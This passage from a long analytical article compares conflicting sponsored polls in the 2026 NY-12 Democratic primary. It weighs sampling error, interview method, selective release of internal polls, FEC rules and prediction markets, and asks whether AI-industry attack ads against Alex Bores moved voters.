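The gap on Bores shrinks only slightly, to 8 points, but it is now based on about 426 people in one poll and 159 in the other, which raises its standard error to 3.9 points. A gap of 2.0 standard errors is about the largest that chance would usually produce.

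Excluding minor candidates and undecided voters widens the other gaps between the polls. Lasher's grows to 16 points, or 4.8 standard errors, and Schlossberg's grows from 5 to 18 points, or 4.0 standard errors. Of the respondents who chose one of the four main candidates, two-thirds in Schoen Cooperman's poll picked a famous name, Schlossberg or Conway, while a majority in Public Policy Polling's picked a legislator.

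The comparison assumes that the respondents it leaves out would have split among the four candidates as the others did. That may be wrong, because people who prefer a little-known candidate probably follow the race more closely than most and might have chosen a legislator from a shorter list. But even if all 11% had gone to Bores and Lasher, the two together would have had 28%, still 11 points less than in Public Policy Polling's survey.

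A more realistic estimate keeps Schoen Cooperman's split among the four candidates but assumes that 70% of respondents chose one of them, as in Public Policy Polling's survey. Bores would rise from 11% to 14.5% and Lasher from 6% to 8%. The candidate list and the larger number of undecided voters would then account for about 5 of the 22 points.

### Conway's poll as a check

GQR's poll for Conway's campaign tests that estimate because it offered voters nearly the same choices as Public Policy Polling did. City & State reported that GQR's interviewers asked people to pick Conway, Bores, Lasher, Schlossberg or "some other candidate". About 4% wanted someone else, compared with 11% in Schoen Cooperman's poll.

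The longer list does not seem to have been the main reason for the legislators' poor results. If it had been, they should have done much better with GQR, but they had 22% between them, far closer to Schoen Cooperman's 17% than to Public Policy Polling's 39%. Scaling Schoen Cooperman's results so that 63% of people choose one of the four, as in GQR's poll, gives Schlossberg 27%, Conway 15%, Bores 13% and Lasher 7%. GQR's figures were 25%, 16%, 11% and 11%.

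The dates also make a sudden change of opinion an unlikely explanation. GQR interviewed people from February 25 to March 2, a period that included both days of Public Policy Polling's survey. If support for Bores and Lasher had risen sharply after Schoen Cooperman finished, GQR's poll should have shown most of the change.

GQR and Schoen Cooperman found the same level of support for Bores, and both differ from Public Policy Polling by more than chance would explain. GQR put Lasher at 11%, which is 8 points (3.8 standard errors) below Public Policy Polling's figure and 5 points (2.6 standard errors) above Schoen Cooperman's. Of the two AI networks' polls, Public Policy Polling's may therefore have overstated Lasher's support and Schoen Cooperman's may have understated it.

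The polls' agreement on Bores is weaker evidence than it looks, because both sponsors wanted him to do badly. Political insiders considered Bores and Lasher the front-runners, according to City & State, so Conway's campaign clearly stood to benefit from a poll that put him ahead of both. His 5-point lead over each of them was also barely larger than the poll's margin of error, which was 4.5 points even before weighting. The campaign declined to share the full crosstabs with City & State, whose reporters also did not see the full questionnaire, so they could not check how old the respondents were or what the interviewers asked before the vote question.

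### Age, sex and neighborhood

The firms might have disagreed because they expected different people to vote. Public Policy Polling's crosstabs allow a test of this. Multiplying Bores's share in each age group by that group's share of the sample, from youngest to oldest, roughly reproduces his published result:

0.30 × 31% + 0.30 × 22% + 0.40 × 10% = 19.9%

An older electorate might have 20% of its voters aged 18 to 45, 30% aged 46 to 65 and 50% over 65. Bores would then have

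0.20 × 31% + 0.30 × 22% + 0.50 × 10% = 17.8%

Bores loses only 2 points if the electorate is modestly older. Lasher stays at 19% and Schlossberg rises to 19%, so Bores drops from first to third, though the race is still a statistical tie. A modest change in the age mix could therefore have undone Carson's claim that Bores was leading, but it explains less than a quarter of the gap between the polls. Bores would fall to 11% only if people over 65 cast about 94% of the votes.

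Public Policy Polling's sample does not look unusually young either. In mid-March, people 65 and older made up 43% of the sample in Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026), which had Bores at 19%.

Sex explains even less of the gap between the polls. Bores did much better among men, but he had 13% among women, so he would have been above Schoen Cooperman's figure even if all the voters were women.

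Support for Bores and Lasher individually varies a great deal by neighborhood, but their combined support hardly varies. Sampling more people from the West Side would lower Bores's share and raise Lasher's, and sampling more from the East Side would do the opposite. A different mix of neighborhoods therefore would not easily explain why Schoen Cooperman found low support for both men.

Education has a similar effect. People without a four-year degree made up 20% of Public Policy Polling's sample. Doubling their share would lower Bores to about 16% but raise Lasher to about 21%.

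The table compares some of Public Policy Polling's subgroups with the other two polls.

| Respondents | Bores | Lasher | Bores and Lasher together | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Policy Polling, everyone | 20% | 19% | 39% | 18% | 13% |
| Over 65 only | 10% | 19% | 29% | 23% | 16% |
| Landline only | 7% | 21% | 28% | 23% | 18% |
| East Side only | 30% | 8% | 38% | 17% | 17% |
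| West Side only | 11% | 30% | 41% | 19% | 9% |
| GQR, everyone | 11% | 11% | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Schoen Cooperman, everyone | 11% | 6% | 17% | 23% | 13% |

Public Policy Polling's respondents over 65 look very much like GQR's full sample, but were 8 points more likely to choose Lasher. An implausibly old sample could in principle explain Bores's 11% in GQR's poll, but not Lasher's 6%.

### Text messages and landlines

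Public Policy Polling conducted two-thirds of its interviews by text, which could help lesser-known candidates. People answering by text can take their time reading the names, while people listening to a recorded call hear each name only briefly, and a familiar name is easier to remember. The two methods also reach different people. Few younger voters have a landline, and those who answer a political text are probably more interested in politics than average.

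The crosstabs fit this explanation for Bores, who had 26% by text and 7% by landline, but not for Lasher, who had 18% by text and 21% by landline, a difference well within its margin of error. If Public Policy Polling had used only landlines, its result for Bores would have fallen below Schoen Cooperman's, and the gap between the two polls on Lasher would have grown from 13 points to 15.

It is also hard to tell whether the difference for Bores comes from the method or from the age of the people it reached, because the published results do not show how older people answered by text or how younger people answered by landline. If all of the roughly 207 landline respondents were over 65, they would make up most of the 243 or so people in that age group. Bores had 10% in the whole group and 7% among landline respondents, so he would need about 27% among the 36 older people who answered by text.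 That is almost the same as his 26% among all text respondents, so his apparent weakness among older voters could come largely from the landline interviews. But older people may instead have disliked Bores however they answered.

Schoen Cooperman's interview method is unknown, so the firms can't be compared directly on this point. GQR's result does show that a telephone poll could find the same 11% for Bores. GQR called cell phones as well as landlines, which makes its poll a better comparison than Public Policy Polling's landline interviews alone.

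Telephone interviewing does not seem to have been enough by itself to keep the legislators' numbers down. In April, Honan Strategy Group (2026) interviewed 300 likely voters by landline and cell phone and found Lasher at 28% and Bores at 19%, or 47% combined. Emerson College Polling's *New York City 2026 Congressional Polling* reports a May survey by text and email that had the two at 42% combined. Both candidates had become better known since February, so these polls don't settle what happened then.

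### The order of the questions and names

Public Policy Polling asked for opinions of the candidates before asking the vote question. That order can reduce a famous candidate's advantage, because it reminds respondents of lesser-known candidates, such as a state legislator, just before they choose.

Hart Research Associates also asked for opinions first, and its poll put both legislators higher than GQR's or Schoen Cooperman's did. But the question order in the GQR and Schoen Cooperman polls is unknown, so they may also have asked for opinions first.

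Public Policy Polling's landline interviews provide slight evidence of this effect. Only 17% of landline respondents had a favorable opinion of Lasher and 77% had no opinion, yet 21% said they would vote for him, so at least 4% chose him without having said they liked him. By contrast, 37% of landline respondents had a favorable opinion of each of the famous candidates, Conway and Schlossberg, but only 18% said they would vote for Conway and 23% for Schlossberg.

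Some of Lasher's voters may have picked a name they had just heard. Others may have known that Nadler endorsed him, even if they had no opinion of Lasher. The 4% is a minimum, since some people who liked Lasher probably preferred another candidate, but it amounts to little more than 1 point in the full sample.

The order of the names, with Bores first and Schlossberg last, may also have mattered. People reading a list tend to favor names near the top, while people listening to one tend to favor names they hear last. If the firm did not shuffle the names, text interviews would have helped Bores and landline interviews would have helped Schlossberg.

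The results fit that prediction. Bores did much better by text, while Schlossberg had 15% by text and 23% by landline. But age could have produced the same pattern, because Schlossberg did better among older people and Bores among younger ones.

### How much each explanation could account for

The table ranks the explanations by how much of the legislators' combined gap each could account for. The interview method row compares Public Policy Polling's full sample with its landline respondents, and the age row uses the electorate in which half the voters are over 65. The figures for chance are 95% margins of error.

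| Explanation | Bores's 9-point gap | Lasher's 13-point gap | Combined 22-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview method | Up to 13 points | None | Up to 11 points |
| Chance | Up to 5 points | Up to 4 points | Up to 6 points |
| Candidate list and undecided voters | 3.5 points | 2 points | About 5 points |
| Age | 2 points | Almost none | 2 points |
| Side of Manhattan | Opposite effect to Lasher's | Opposite effect to Bores's | Almost none |
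| Question and name order | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Interview method ranks first among the explanations only if Schoen Cooperman relied heavily on telephone calls. Its effect overlaps with that of age, so adding the two rows would count some of the same people twice.

The gap in Bores's support between the two polls is the easier one to explain. The candidate list and undecided voters account for 3.5 points, and a somewhat older sample accounts for another 2. The remaining 3.5 points are less than the margin of error, and a difference in interview method could also explain them. Both firms could have gotten their results without doing anything improper.

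Lasher's 13-point gap between the two polls is harder to explain. The candidate list and an unusually large chance error would together account for about 6 of those points. Age, interview method and education don't help explain the rest, and a sample drawn mainly from the East Side would have raised Bores's result.

The order of the questions may explain some of the remaining 7 points. One firm may also have reached more people who knew the race well. In the Hart Research Associates poll, 38% of respondents familiar with all four main candidates chose Bores and 24% chose Lasher, compared with 19% and 14% of the full sample. A poll that reached more of these voters would show higher support for Bores and Lasher, and weighting by age, sex or neighborhood would not necessarily correct the difference.

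But Public Policy Polling's respondents did not seem especially well informed. Most had no opinion of Bores, and two-thirds had none of Lasher. Testing the idea properly would require the same figures from Schoen Cooperman, as well as its questionnaire and interview method.

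## Why sponsors publish polls and how far such polls lean

A group that pays for polls sees the results before anyone else and can decide which ones to publish. Suppose it pays for three equally well-made polls of the same race. Chance will put its candidate a little too high in some and a little too low in others. If the group publishes only the best result for its candidate, it overstates the candidate's support, even though an outsider checking that poll's method would find nothing wrong.

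### The best of several polls

The results of repeated polls form a bell curve around the true figure, and the highest of three is on average 3 / (2√π) = 0.85 standard errors too high. For Bores's 20% among 608 respondents, the standard error is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 608), or 1.6 points, so a sponsor that published only the highest of three polls would overstate his share by about 1.4 points on average.

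A sponsor may care more about who is ahead. The standard error on Bores's lead over Lasher is 2.5 points, so the largest lead in three polls would be about 2.1 points too large on average. The published lead was 1 point. If the pro-Bores side had picked that poll from three, the best guess would be that Bores was about a point behind.

| Polls to choose from | Average overstatement in standard errors | Overstatement of Bores's share | Overstatement of his lead over Lasher |
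|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.4 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.9 points | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.5 points | 3.9 points |

Choosing which polls to publish explains much less of the 9-point gap between the two networks' polls. If Bores's allies had published the highest of three results and Leading the Future the lowest of three, the published results would differ by about 3 points on average. If each side had chosen from ten polls, the difference would be about 5 points, but neither is likely to have bought ten polls of a House primary by early March.

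The known evidence shows little sign that either side released its polls selectively. Leading the Future had two February polls and gave Transformer the one in which Bores did slightly better, perhaps because it was newer. On the other side, Briefly refers to "the most recent Dream NYC poll", which may suggest there was an earlier one, but the wording could just be loose. Either side may also have had polls it never released.

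Sponsors' selective release of polls is easier to see when an unreleased poll comes out later. New Jersey Globe reported that a private poll of a 2026 Democratic House primary in New Jersey, taken around April 1, had Adam Hamawy at 5% and the leader at 16%. His side released a later poll that put him first. A super PAC had begun advertising for him between the two polls, so both may have been accurate, but the public saw only the favorable one at the time.

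### How large the lean is

Internal polls are those that campaigns or closely allied groups pay for. In *Why you should mostly ignore "internal polls"*, the forecaster Nate Silver estimated that published ones lean toward the sponsor by an average of about 3 points in presidential races and somewhat more in races for Congress. Older academic estimates range from 2 to 4 points. Analysts can track the bias over many elections because polls published with their dates and sample sizes enter public databases.

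During a campaign there is no result yet, so Silver's model compares a sponsor's polls with other polls of the same race and adjusts for the difference. In 2024, that adjustment made a set of Trump campaign polls match the public averages almost exactly. The method needs independent polls, but all three polls that Transformer cited in March came from sponsors with a stake in the race. Ballotpedia notes that internal polls are the only ones available in many primaries.

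Analysts usually measure a poll's lean by the error in the lead between two candidates, and a 3-point error in the lead can mean an error of only 1.5 points in each candidate's share. Correcting both networks' polls by 1.5 points would put Bores at 18.5% in one and 12.5% in the other, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 6. Correcting each by 3 points would narrow it to 3. Ordinary leans in opposite directions could therefore account for between a third and two-thirds of the gap. Some of this would overlap with the effect of the polls' different methods, because choosing a favorable method is one way to produce a lean. Silver's figures also cover sponsors promoting a candidate, whereas Leading the Future was trying to stop one.

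It is less clear that the same average holds in primaries. Courtney Kennedy of the polling firm Ipsos told PBS that primary polls have about three times the error of rigorous national polls, which makes a lean of a few points hard to detect. Some sponsored polls have missed by wide margins. In 2014 an internal poll had Eric Cantor, then the House majority leader, 34 points ahead in his Republican primary, and he lost by 11. In August 2026, according to Washington Monthly (2026), an internal poll put the Hawaii congressional candidate Jarrett Keohokalole 7 points ahead shortly before he lost by 21. In Michigan, polls tied to Abdul El-Sayed's Senate campaign gave him double-digit leads, and he won by one point.

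Such cases can't establish an average, because people remember them for being so wrong. In Michigan, several late independent polls also had El-Sayed well ahead, so sponsorship can't fully explain the error. Adam Carlson, who polled for a committee supporting El-Sayed, concluded that he had expected too few older, poorer and rural voters. He suggested that contacting people by text might also have made his sample too young.

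Public Policy Polling has a better record. A later article in Washington Monthly (2026) reported that its surveys repeatedly came close to the results in the 2026 Democratic primaries while other polls missed badly. In Minnesota's Senate primary, the firm had Peggy Flanagan 14 points ahead in a poll for a group whose political committee backed her, while the independent pollster SurveyUSA had her 2 points behind. Morris (2026) noted that the polls underestimated Flanagan, so the sponsored poll was probably closer. This record makes it less likely that the firm skewed its results to please the side supporting Bores, but we can't tell from it whether that side held back other polls.

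### Other ways to get a better result

Selective release can't be the only cause of the lean. After the 2012 election, a reporter obtained Mitt Romney's internal polls, including ones the campaign had never published, and Silver found that they leaned toward Romney by almost 5 points on average. Public polls also leaned toward Romney, but less.

An earlier Silver article, excerpted in Hot Air's *When internal polls mislead, a whole campaign may be to blame* (2012), argues that campaigns bear more of the blame than selective release alone would suggest. Pollsters also decide who is likely to vote, how to word the questions, which candidates to list and how hard to press undecided people for an answer. Even pollsters acting in good faith can tend to make the choices their client would like.

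David Crowley's campaign for governor of Wisconsin used two of these choices openly. Public Policy Polling found him almost 20 points behind Francesca Hong in the Democratic primary. The firm then gave respondents information about both candidates and asked again. It also weighted the sample to include more older voters, as in 2022. With both changes, the poll showed a tie. Crowley later won the nomination, so the adjusted result was closer to the outcome than the original. That doesn't make the technique reliable, because respondents had just heard information chosen by the campaign when they answered the second time.

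Pressing undecided voters would have changed little in New York. When Hart Research Associates asked them which way they leaned, Schlossberg gained 2 points and Bores 1, and 28% still had no preference. The age mix mattered more, since Bores would have lost his lead with even a modestly older electorate. A sponsor could have applied several turnout assumptions to the same interviews, at almost no extra cost, and published the most favorable result.

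A sponsor can also draw attention to a favorable subgroup. The Hart results include a separate column for respondents familiar with all four main candidates, and this group strongly favored Bores. It included at most about 174 of the 404 respondents, because 57% did not know Lasher. The results don't identify a client, but Hart asked whether respondents had received messages about Bores and didn't ask the same about anyone else, so the client was probably most interested in him.

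Some analysts think the suspicion goes too far. Nathan Gonzales, publisher of the newsletter Inside Elections, told Askarinam (*In defense of internal polling*, 2024) that partisan pollsters need good data because campaigns use it to make multimillion-dollar decisions. Natalie Jackson of GQR, the firm that later polled for Conway, said that every poll is meant to be accurate, even if the campaign is strategic about which one it releases.

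Silver reasonably replies that campaigns often need consistency more than accuracy. If every poll is 5 points too favorable, a campaign can still tell which states are closest and whether a message is working. Leading the Future could likewise have looked for movement between its two February polls even if both put Bores too low, though such polls could mislead everyone else about who was winning.

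### What a sponsor gains

Cooper (2026) urged readers to ignore two internal polls in North Carolina because their release is "intended to help their candidate". Such polls help mostly by influencing donors, endorsers and rivals. Donors don't want to waste money on someone who can't win, and a weak rival may drop out. Askarinam gives the example of Bernie Moreno, whose Ohio Senate campaign released a poll in December 2023 showing him ahead in the Republican primary. Donald Trump endorsed him about a week later, although the poll may not have influenced the endorsement.

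Conway's poll had an obvious promotional purpose. GQR titled its memo "Conway Competitive" and stressed that he was in second place. He trailed Schlossberg by 9 points, but second place was worth publicizing for a candidate who had entered the race in January.

The AI networks also had an audience outside the district in legislators who were thinking of regulating AI. A poll with Bores in first place would give them reason to think they could survive a campaign like Leading the Future's, while a poll with him at 11% would give them reason to think they could not. Each network's donors would also want to know whether their donations were having an effect.

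Voters also have reason to care who is viable. Because the candidate with the most votes wins, someone whose favorite has no chance may do better to support the most acceptable of the leading candidates. A voter who likes a minor candidate but mainly wants to stop Schlossberg would have reason to choose Bores or Lasher based on Public First's poll, but Conway based on Leading the Future's, since Conway was second in that poll.

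That effect has limits. A study described in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Individuals Find Polls That Favor Their Candidates More Credible* found that people are more likely to believe a poll when their preferred candidate leads it. A poll with Bores in first place would therefore be most convincing to people who already supported him, and supporters of other candidates would be harder to persuade.

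### When a campaign may use someone else's poll

A super PAC may not make in-kind contributions (gifts of something other than money) to the candidate it supports, and a private poll can count as one. Under the FEC regulation 11 CFR 106.4, reproduced in eCFR's *Allocations of Candidate and Committee Activities*, a campaign receives an in-kind contribution when it accepts a poll that someone else bought. The campaign has accepted the poll if it asked for the results, uses them, or fails to tell the giver that it refuses them.

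A campaign may use any part of a poll that was already public when the campaign received it, without this counting as a contribution, provided that the campaign did not request, authorize, prearrange or coordinate the publication. Once Transformer had published Public First's numbers, Bores's campaign could have quoted them to donors, as long as it had played no part in the release.

The exception covers only the parts that are public. The candidates' shares alone would have been little help in planning, but Public Policy Polling's full results also show which voters Bores was weak with, and his campaign could have used that to decide where to send volunteers. An allied group would therefore have good reason to publish even the unflattering crosstabs, though there is no evidence that this was the sponsor's motive.

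The legal value of a private poll falls over time. If a campaign receives the results within 15 days after the first recipient does, its full share of the cost counts as a contribution. The amount falls to 50% after 15 days, to 5% after 60 days and to nothing after 180 days. A share worth $20,000 would count as $10,000 after three weeks and $1,000 after three months. For a poll finished in late February, the 180 days would end in late August, two months after the primary.

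### The reaction in March

Local newspapers named different front-runners depending on which poll they used. On March 11, PoliticsNY's *Schlossberg, Bores see early strength in NY-12 Congressional primary* described Lasher and Conway as close behind Schlossberg and Bores. Three days later, West Side Spirit called Schlossberg the leader, citing the Conway and Leading the Future polls but not Public First's. Patch, using the version Dream NYC published, named Bores and Lasher as the front-runners.

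The coverage gave readers some warning about the sponsors, as Patch explained that Dream NYC supported Bores and West Side Spirit mentioned that Leading the Future was running ads against him. But the early polls kept circulating after they were out of date. Our Town's *Alex Bores Picks Up Big Endorsement from DC 37 Union*, about his endorsement by the city's largest public-employee union, still relied on the Conway and Leading the Future polls.

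Prediction markets suggested a different result. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a candidate wins, so a price of 57 cents implies a chance of about 57%. Solflare's *NY-12 Democratic nominee?*, which relays prices from the market Kalshi, had Lasher at 57%, Bores at 26% and Schlossberg at 14% in a copy saved on February 16. Lasher was still well ahead in the markets when Transformer published the two polls around March 10.

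These prices did not necessarily contradict the polls, because a candidate's chance of winning can differ from his poll share. With about a third of voters undecided and more than three months left, traders could reasonably expect Lasher to overtake better-known rivals. He already had Nadler's endorsement, and on March 12 he gained the support of Michael Bloomberg, who was reportedly ready to spend up to $5 million on the race.

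Prediction Hunt's *Bores Falls to 23% to Win NY-12 Nom* puts Bores's chance of winning the nomination at 34% on March 28 and 23% by about April 7. It attributes the fall to his 11% in the polls, but that figure was already public when his market price was higher, and the article leaves out the poll that had him at 20%. It also wrongly says that the market would settle on May 1, so its account deserves some caution.

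Sponsored polls can sway traders. In Hawaii, traders raised Keohokalole's chances on Kalshi to 70% in the final hours, apparently because of his leaked internal polls. But in New York they were right to keep Lasher ahead of Schlossberg, who led two of the three March polls. By the week before the primary, only Lasher and Bores had at least a 10% chance on Kalshi (2026).

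## Whether the ads were moving voters

Brad Carson pointed to a good result for Bores, and Leading the Future pointed to a bad one. Neither side offered an estimate of the share Bores would have had without the ads, which is needed to measure their effect.

Neither poll shows whether the ads moved voters, because neither measures how much support Bores would have had without them. The poll that Public First gave to Transformer had him in first place with 20%. That would be a 6-point loss if he would have had 26% without any ads, but a gain if he would have had 15%. Leading the Future's poll had him at 11%, but he could have been at 11% before the first ad ran.

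No published poll of the race seems to date from before Think Big's first purchase on December 10, 2025, so there is no rough starting point for comparison. City & State (2026) covered the group's second attack ad in January, before Leading the Future's first published poll. Bores's allies were also running ads by the time of the later polls, so even a perfect before-and-after comparison would have measured the combined effect of both campaigns. If the attacks had lowered his support by 4 points and his allies' ads had raised it by 4, the comparison would have shown no change.

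### The trend in Leading the Future's polls

Leading the Future's two February polls allowed one comparison over time. Bores rose slightly, from 9% to 11%, after more attacks. Given the margin of error, the actual change could have been anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7.

Polls this small could have detected only a very large effect. Pollsters often want an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 95% level of confidence. For two polls of n people each, with a candidate at share p, the smallest change that meets this standard is about

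detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

where 1.96 is the usual allowance for chance and 0.84 is the extra needed for the 80%. With a share of 10% and 300 interviews in each poll, it comes to 2.8 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 300), or about 7 points. For a fall from 9% the threshold is a little under 6 points, because small shares vary less, but a fall that large would have wiped out more than half of Bores's support. Detecting a 3-point change would have taken about 1,600 interviews in each poll, and a 2-point change about 3,500.

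Lasher's numbers show how little these polls could pick up. Nadler endorsed him on February 9, the last day of the first poll. That was probably the most valuable endorsement in the race, yet Lasher went from 8% to 6%, a drop the endorsement is unlikely to have caused.

### What voters had heard about Bores

The poll that Public First shared has better evidence that the attacks were reaching people. Public Policy Polling asked respondents how much they had seen, heard or read about Bores lately, and 80% answered at least "just a little" (27% "a lot", 28% "some" and 25% "just a little"). The other answer, given by 18%, was that they had heard nothing.

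The firm then asked whether what people had heard about Bores was mostly positive or mostly negative. Of the answers, 56% were mostly negative, 9% were mostly positive, 28% were a mix and 8% were unsure. The published results don't show who was asked this question, but the firm probably skipped people who had heard nothing. Among landline respondents, 27% had heard nothing about Bores, yet only 6% of the answers to the second question were "not sure", a share that should have been much higher if everyone had been asked.

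In that case the 56% applies to about four-fifths of the sample, so about 45% of all respondents had heard mostly negative things. That is still a lot for a state legislator four months before a primary. Outside groups had by then spent about four times as much attacking Bores as supporting him, so the imbalance is roughly what you would expect if people remembered the ads.

But the question also covered news stories, conversations and anything Bores's opponents had said, and the press had reported on both the Palantir ad and his attempt to stop it. People who had heard something negative about him also may not have believed it. The table shows what people had heard about Bores and their opinions of him and Lasher.

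| Group | Heard at least a little about Bores | Heard mostly negative things, among those answering | Bores favorable–unfavorable | Lasher favorable–unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 80% | 56% | 25–19 | 25–9 |
| Aged 18 to 45 | 84% | 58% | 40–10 | 35–15 |
| Aged 46 to 65 | 80% | 52% | 23–18 | 21–8 |
| Older than 65 | 79% | 58% | 15–26 | 21–5 |
| Women | 79% | 55% | 18–23 | 23–7 |
| Men | 84% | 57% | 36–15 | 29–12 |
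| East Side | 82% | 53% | 32–13 | 14–10 |
| West Side | 82% | 60% | 19–26 | 37–7 |
| Answered by text | 86% | 57% | 31–17 | 29–11 |
| Answered by landline | 72% | 55% | 14–24 | 17–6 |

The share who had heard mostly negative things about Bores hardly varied by age, but opinions of him varied widely. The share was 58% in both the youngest and oldest groups, yet the youngest liked him by four to one and the oldest disliked him by almost two to one. Younger people were also more likely to have heard a lot about him (36%, compared with 25% of people over 65).

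Younger voters may have heard the attacks and dismissed them. They may instead have liked Bores from the start, or heard more about him because they already supported him and were following his campaign. One poll can't separate these possibilities.

### Bores compared with Lasher

Lasher is a rough comparison for Bores. Both were Manhattan Assembly members running for the same seat, both had supported the RAISE Act, and 25% of respondents had a favorable opinion of each. But 19% had an unfavorable opinion of Bores and only 9% of Lasher. The same people rated both men, and a 10-point difference is much too large to be due to chance in a sample of 608.

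Most of the difference comes from older voters. Among people over 65, 26% viewed Bores unfavorably, compared with 5% for Lasher. Among people aged 18 to 45, Lasher had the higher unfavorable rating, 15% to 10%. One would expect this pattern if the ads were working, since older people generally watch more cable television, where Think Big had bought several rounds of ads. Older voters also liked Conway (39–16) and Schlossberg (38–20) better than younger voters did, so they weren't simply harsher judges of politicians.

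Still, Lasher is far from a perfect stand-in for Bores without the ads. Bores had worked for Palantir and Lasher had not, and some voters would have disliked that job even if they had learned about it from a newspaper. Lasher also had the support of a popular retiring congressman.

Conway and Schlossberg had unfavorable ratings of 25% and 28%, both higher than Bores's, although the AI networks weren't attacking either of them. Better-known candidates usually have more critics, so a fairer comparison counts only people who had an opinion of the candidate. Among them, 43% were unfavorable to Bores, compared with 45% for Conway, 47% for Schlossberg and 26% for Lasher. Lasher's figure is the exception, and Bores's looks ordinary for a candidate in a contested race.

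Public Policy Polling's results don't include the breakdown that would have helped most, showing how people who had heard mostly negative things about Bores planned to vote. Even that would have needed careful interpretation, because people who already disliked him may have been more likely to remember bad news about him.

### The Hart poll in March

Hart Research Associates polled 404 likely voters from March 9 to 13, about ten days after the Public Policy Polling survey. Bores's campaign appears to have sponsored the poll. Schlossberg led with 22%, followed by Bores with 19%, Lasher with 14%, Conway with 10% and Nina Schwalbe, a health care activist, with 4%. Another 2% chose someone else and 28% were unsure. These figures include undecided voters who leaned toward a candidate.

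The 19% is close to the 20% in the Public Policy Polling survey, but this is weak evidence that the attacks had stopped working or had been offset. Both polls came from Bores's side, different firms conducted them, and the later one was small. A real drop of 4 or 5 points between them could easily have gone unnoticed.

Hart also asked whether people had heard, read, seen or received any communications about Bores in the past few weeks.

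| What people had heard about Bores | Public Policy Polling, among those answering | Hart, among everyone | Hart, among those who had heard something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly negative | 56% | 20% | 49% |
| Mostly positive | 9% | 14% | 34% |
| A mix | 28% | 7% | 17% |

In Hart's poll, 53% had heard nothing, compared with 18% in the earlier one. The difference in wording is a more plausible explanation than a third of the district forgetting about Bores in ten days while the ads were still running. Public Policy Polling offered "just a little" as an answer, which makes it easy for people with only a faint memory to choose it. Hart asked a yes-or-no question about a short period and used the word "communications", which may have made people think of ads and mail.

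The rise in positive answers is more interesting because it appears even among people who had heard something. Jobs and Democracy PAC began advertising for Bores only in mid-February, so more of its ads had time to reach people before Hart's interviews. Differences in wording or in the mix of respondents could also have contributed.

Bores's ratings did not rise compared with Lasher's, as they should have if the supporting ads were improving his image. Both candidates had a 37% favorable rating in Hart's poll, 12 points higher than in Public Policy Polling's. Bores's unfavorable rating was 17% and Lasher's was 6%, almost the same gap as in Public Policy Polling's poll. The higher favorable ratings probably reflect how the two firms asked about opinions. Hart let people choose "somewhat positive", an easy answer for someone with only a vague impression.

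Bores's best result was 38% among voters familiar with all four main candidates, 14 points ahead of Lasher. A campaign could use this to argue that Bores would pull ahead as voters learned about the field, and that the attacks had failed with those who knew it best.

Part of the 38% would appear even if nobody had changed their mind, because people who have never heard of a candidate rarely vote for him, and removing them raises his share. In Hart's poll, 54% could rate Bores. If all his supporters were among them, he had 19 / 54 = 35% of the people who knew who he was. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the others.

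| Candidate | Everyone | Familiar with at least two | Familiar with all four | Share among people who could rate that candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Schlossberg | 22% | 26% | 16% | 33% |
| Alex Bores | 19% | 25% | 38% | 35% |
| Micah Lasher | 14% | 20% | 24% | 33% |
| George Conway | 10% | 13% | 10% | 17% |

Among people who could rate them, Bores, Lasher and Schlossberg were about equally popular. Bores was the only one of the three who did no worse among people who knew all four candidates, which counts in his favor. But those people follow politics closely, and they may have preferred a legislator with a technical background regardless of what they had heard. Telling other voters about all four candidates wouldn't necessarily lead them to vote the same way.

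The group was also small, with no more than about 174 people. Bores's 14-point lead over Lasher is larger than its margin of error only if the group had at least 118.

Hart also found that 56% of Bores's supporters backed him strongly, compared with 46% of Lasher's and 39% of Schlossberg's. This is some evidence that the attacks hadn't shaken his current supporters, but it comes from only about 77 people and excludes anyone the ads had already driven away.

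### Whether the attacks made Bores better known

In March, Bores told people that the attack ads were helping him by making his name better known, West Side Spirit reported. His campaign later called them one of the most "politically inept" advertising campaigns in recent memory, as quoted in *Consider supporting Alex Bores*. It argued that a group of tech investors and Trump supporters had spent a fortune introducing him to Manhattan Democrats.

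The attacks raised Bores's name recognition, according to AI Directory, which summarized a report by The Verge. When he entered the race in October 2025, several of his rivals were better known, according to The Verge Today (2026). In the same article, the political consultant Lis Smith said that airtime costs more in New York than anywhere else in the country and that candidates there are desperate for any they can get. Bores's campaign didn't buy its first New York ads until May 11, according to AI Directory.

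The two polls support the first half of the argument. More respondents had an opinion of Bores than of Lasher, by 44% to 34% in Public Policy Polling's survey and 54% to 43% in Hart's. Bores was still less well known than Schlossberg and Conway. But being well known didn't guarantee votes. Honan's *Polling Results* (2026) reports that Schlossberg was the best-known candidate even in late April, when he was trailing Lasher.

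The second half of the argument is weaker. Bores and Lasher had the same favorable rating in each poll, 25% in one and 37% in the other, so Bores's lead in name recognition came entirely from unfavorable ratings. Among people over 65, Bores had a lower favorable rating than Lasher and a much higher unfavorable one.

The attacks could still have helped him in ways these ratings don't capture. Some people who learned his name from an ad may have looked him up and liked him, while the ads may have put off others who would have liked him. Some voters may have sided with him because of who was attacking him. The attacks also brought him money and press attention. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that by mid-June, groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more supporting him than Leading the Future had spent opposing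 him. Much of that support might not have come if Leading the Future had ignored him.

This suggests that the ads could have hurt Bores among the people who saw them, while Leading the Future's decision to enter the race, and the reaction it provoked, could have helped him in the campaign as a whole.

Bores sounded confident in March. A week before the June vote, he warned in The Nation about what would follow if attack ads could defeat a candidate like him. He may have changed his mind as the spending grew, but a candidate also has reasons to sound confident early in a race and alarmed near the end, so neither statement is good evidence of what the ads did.

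Leading the Future's silence after Bores lost is also weak evidence of whether its ads moved voters. A critic of the network told Axios that it had not celebrated because "they know they were not responsible for it" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). But the winner had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so the network had little to celebrate even if its ads had worked.

### What experiments on political ads have found

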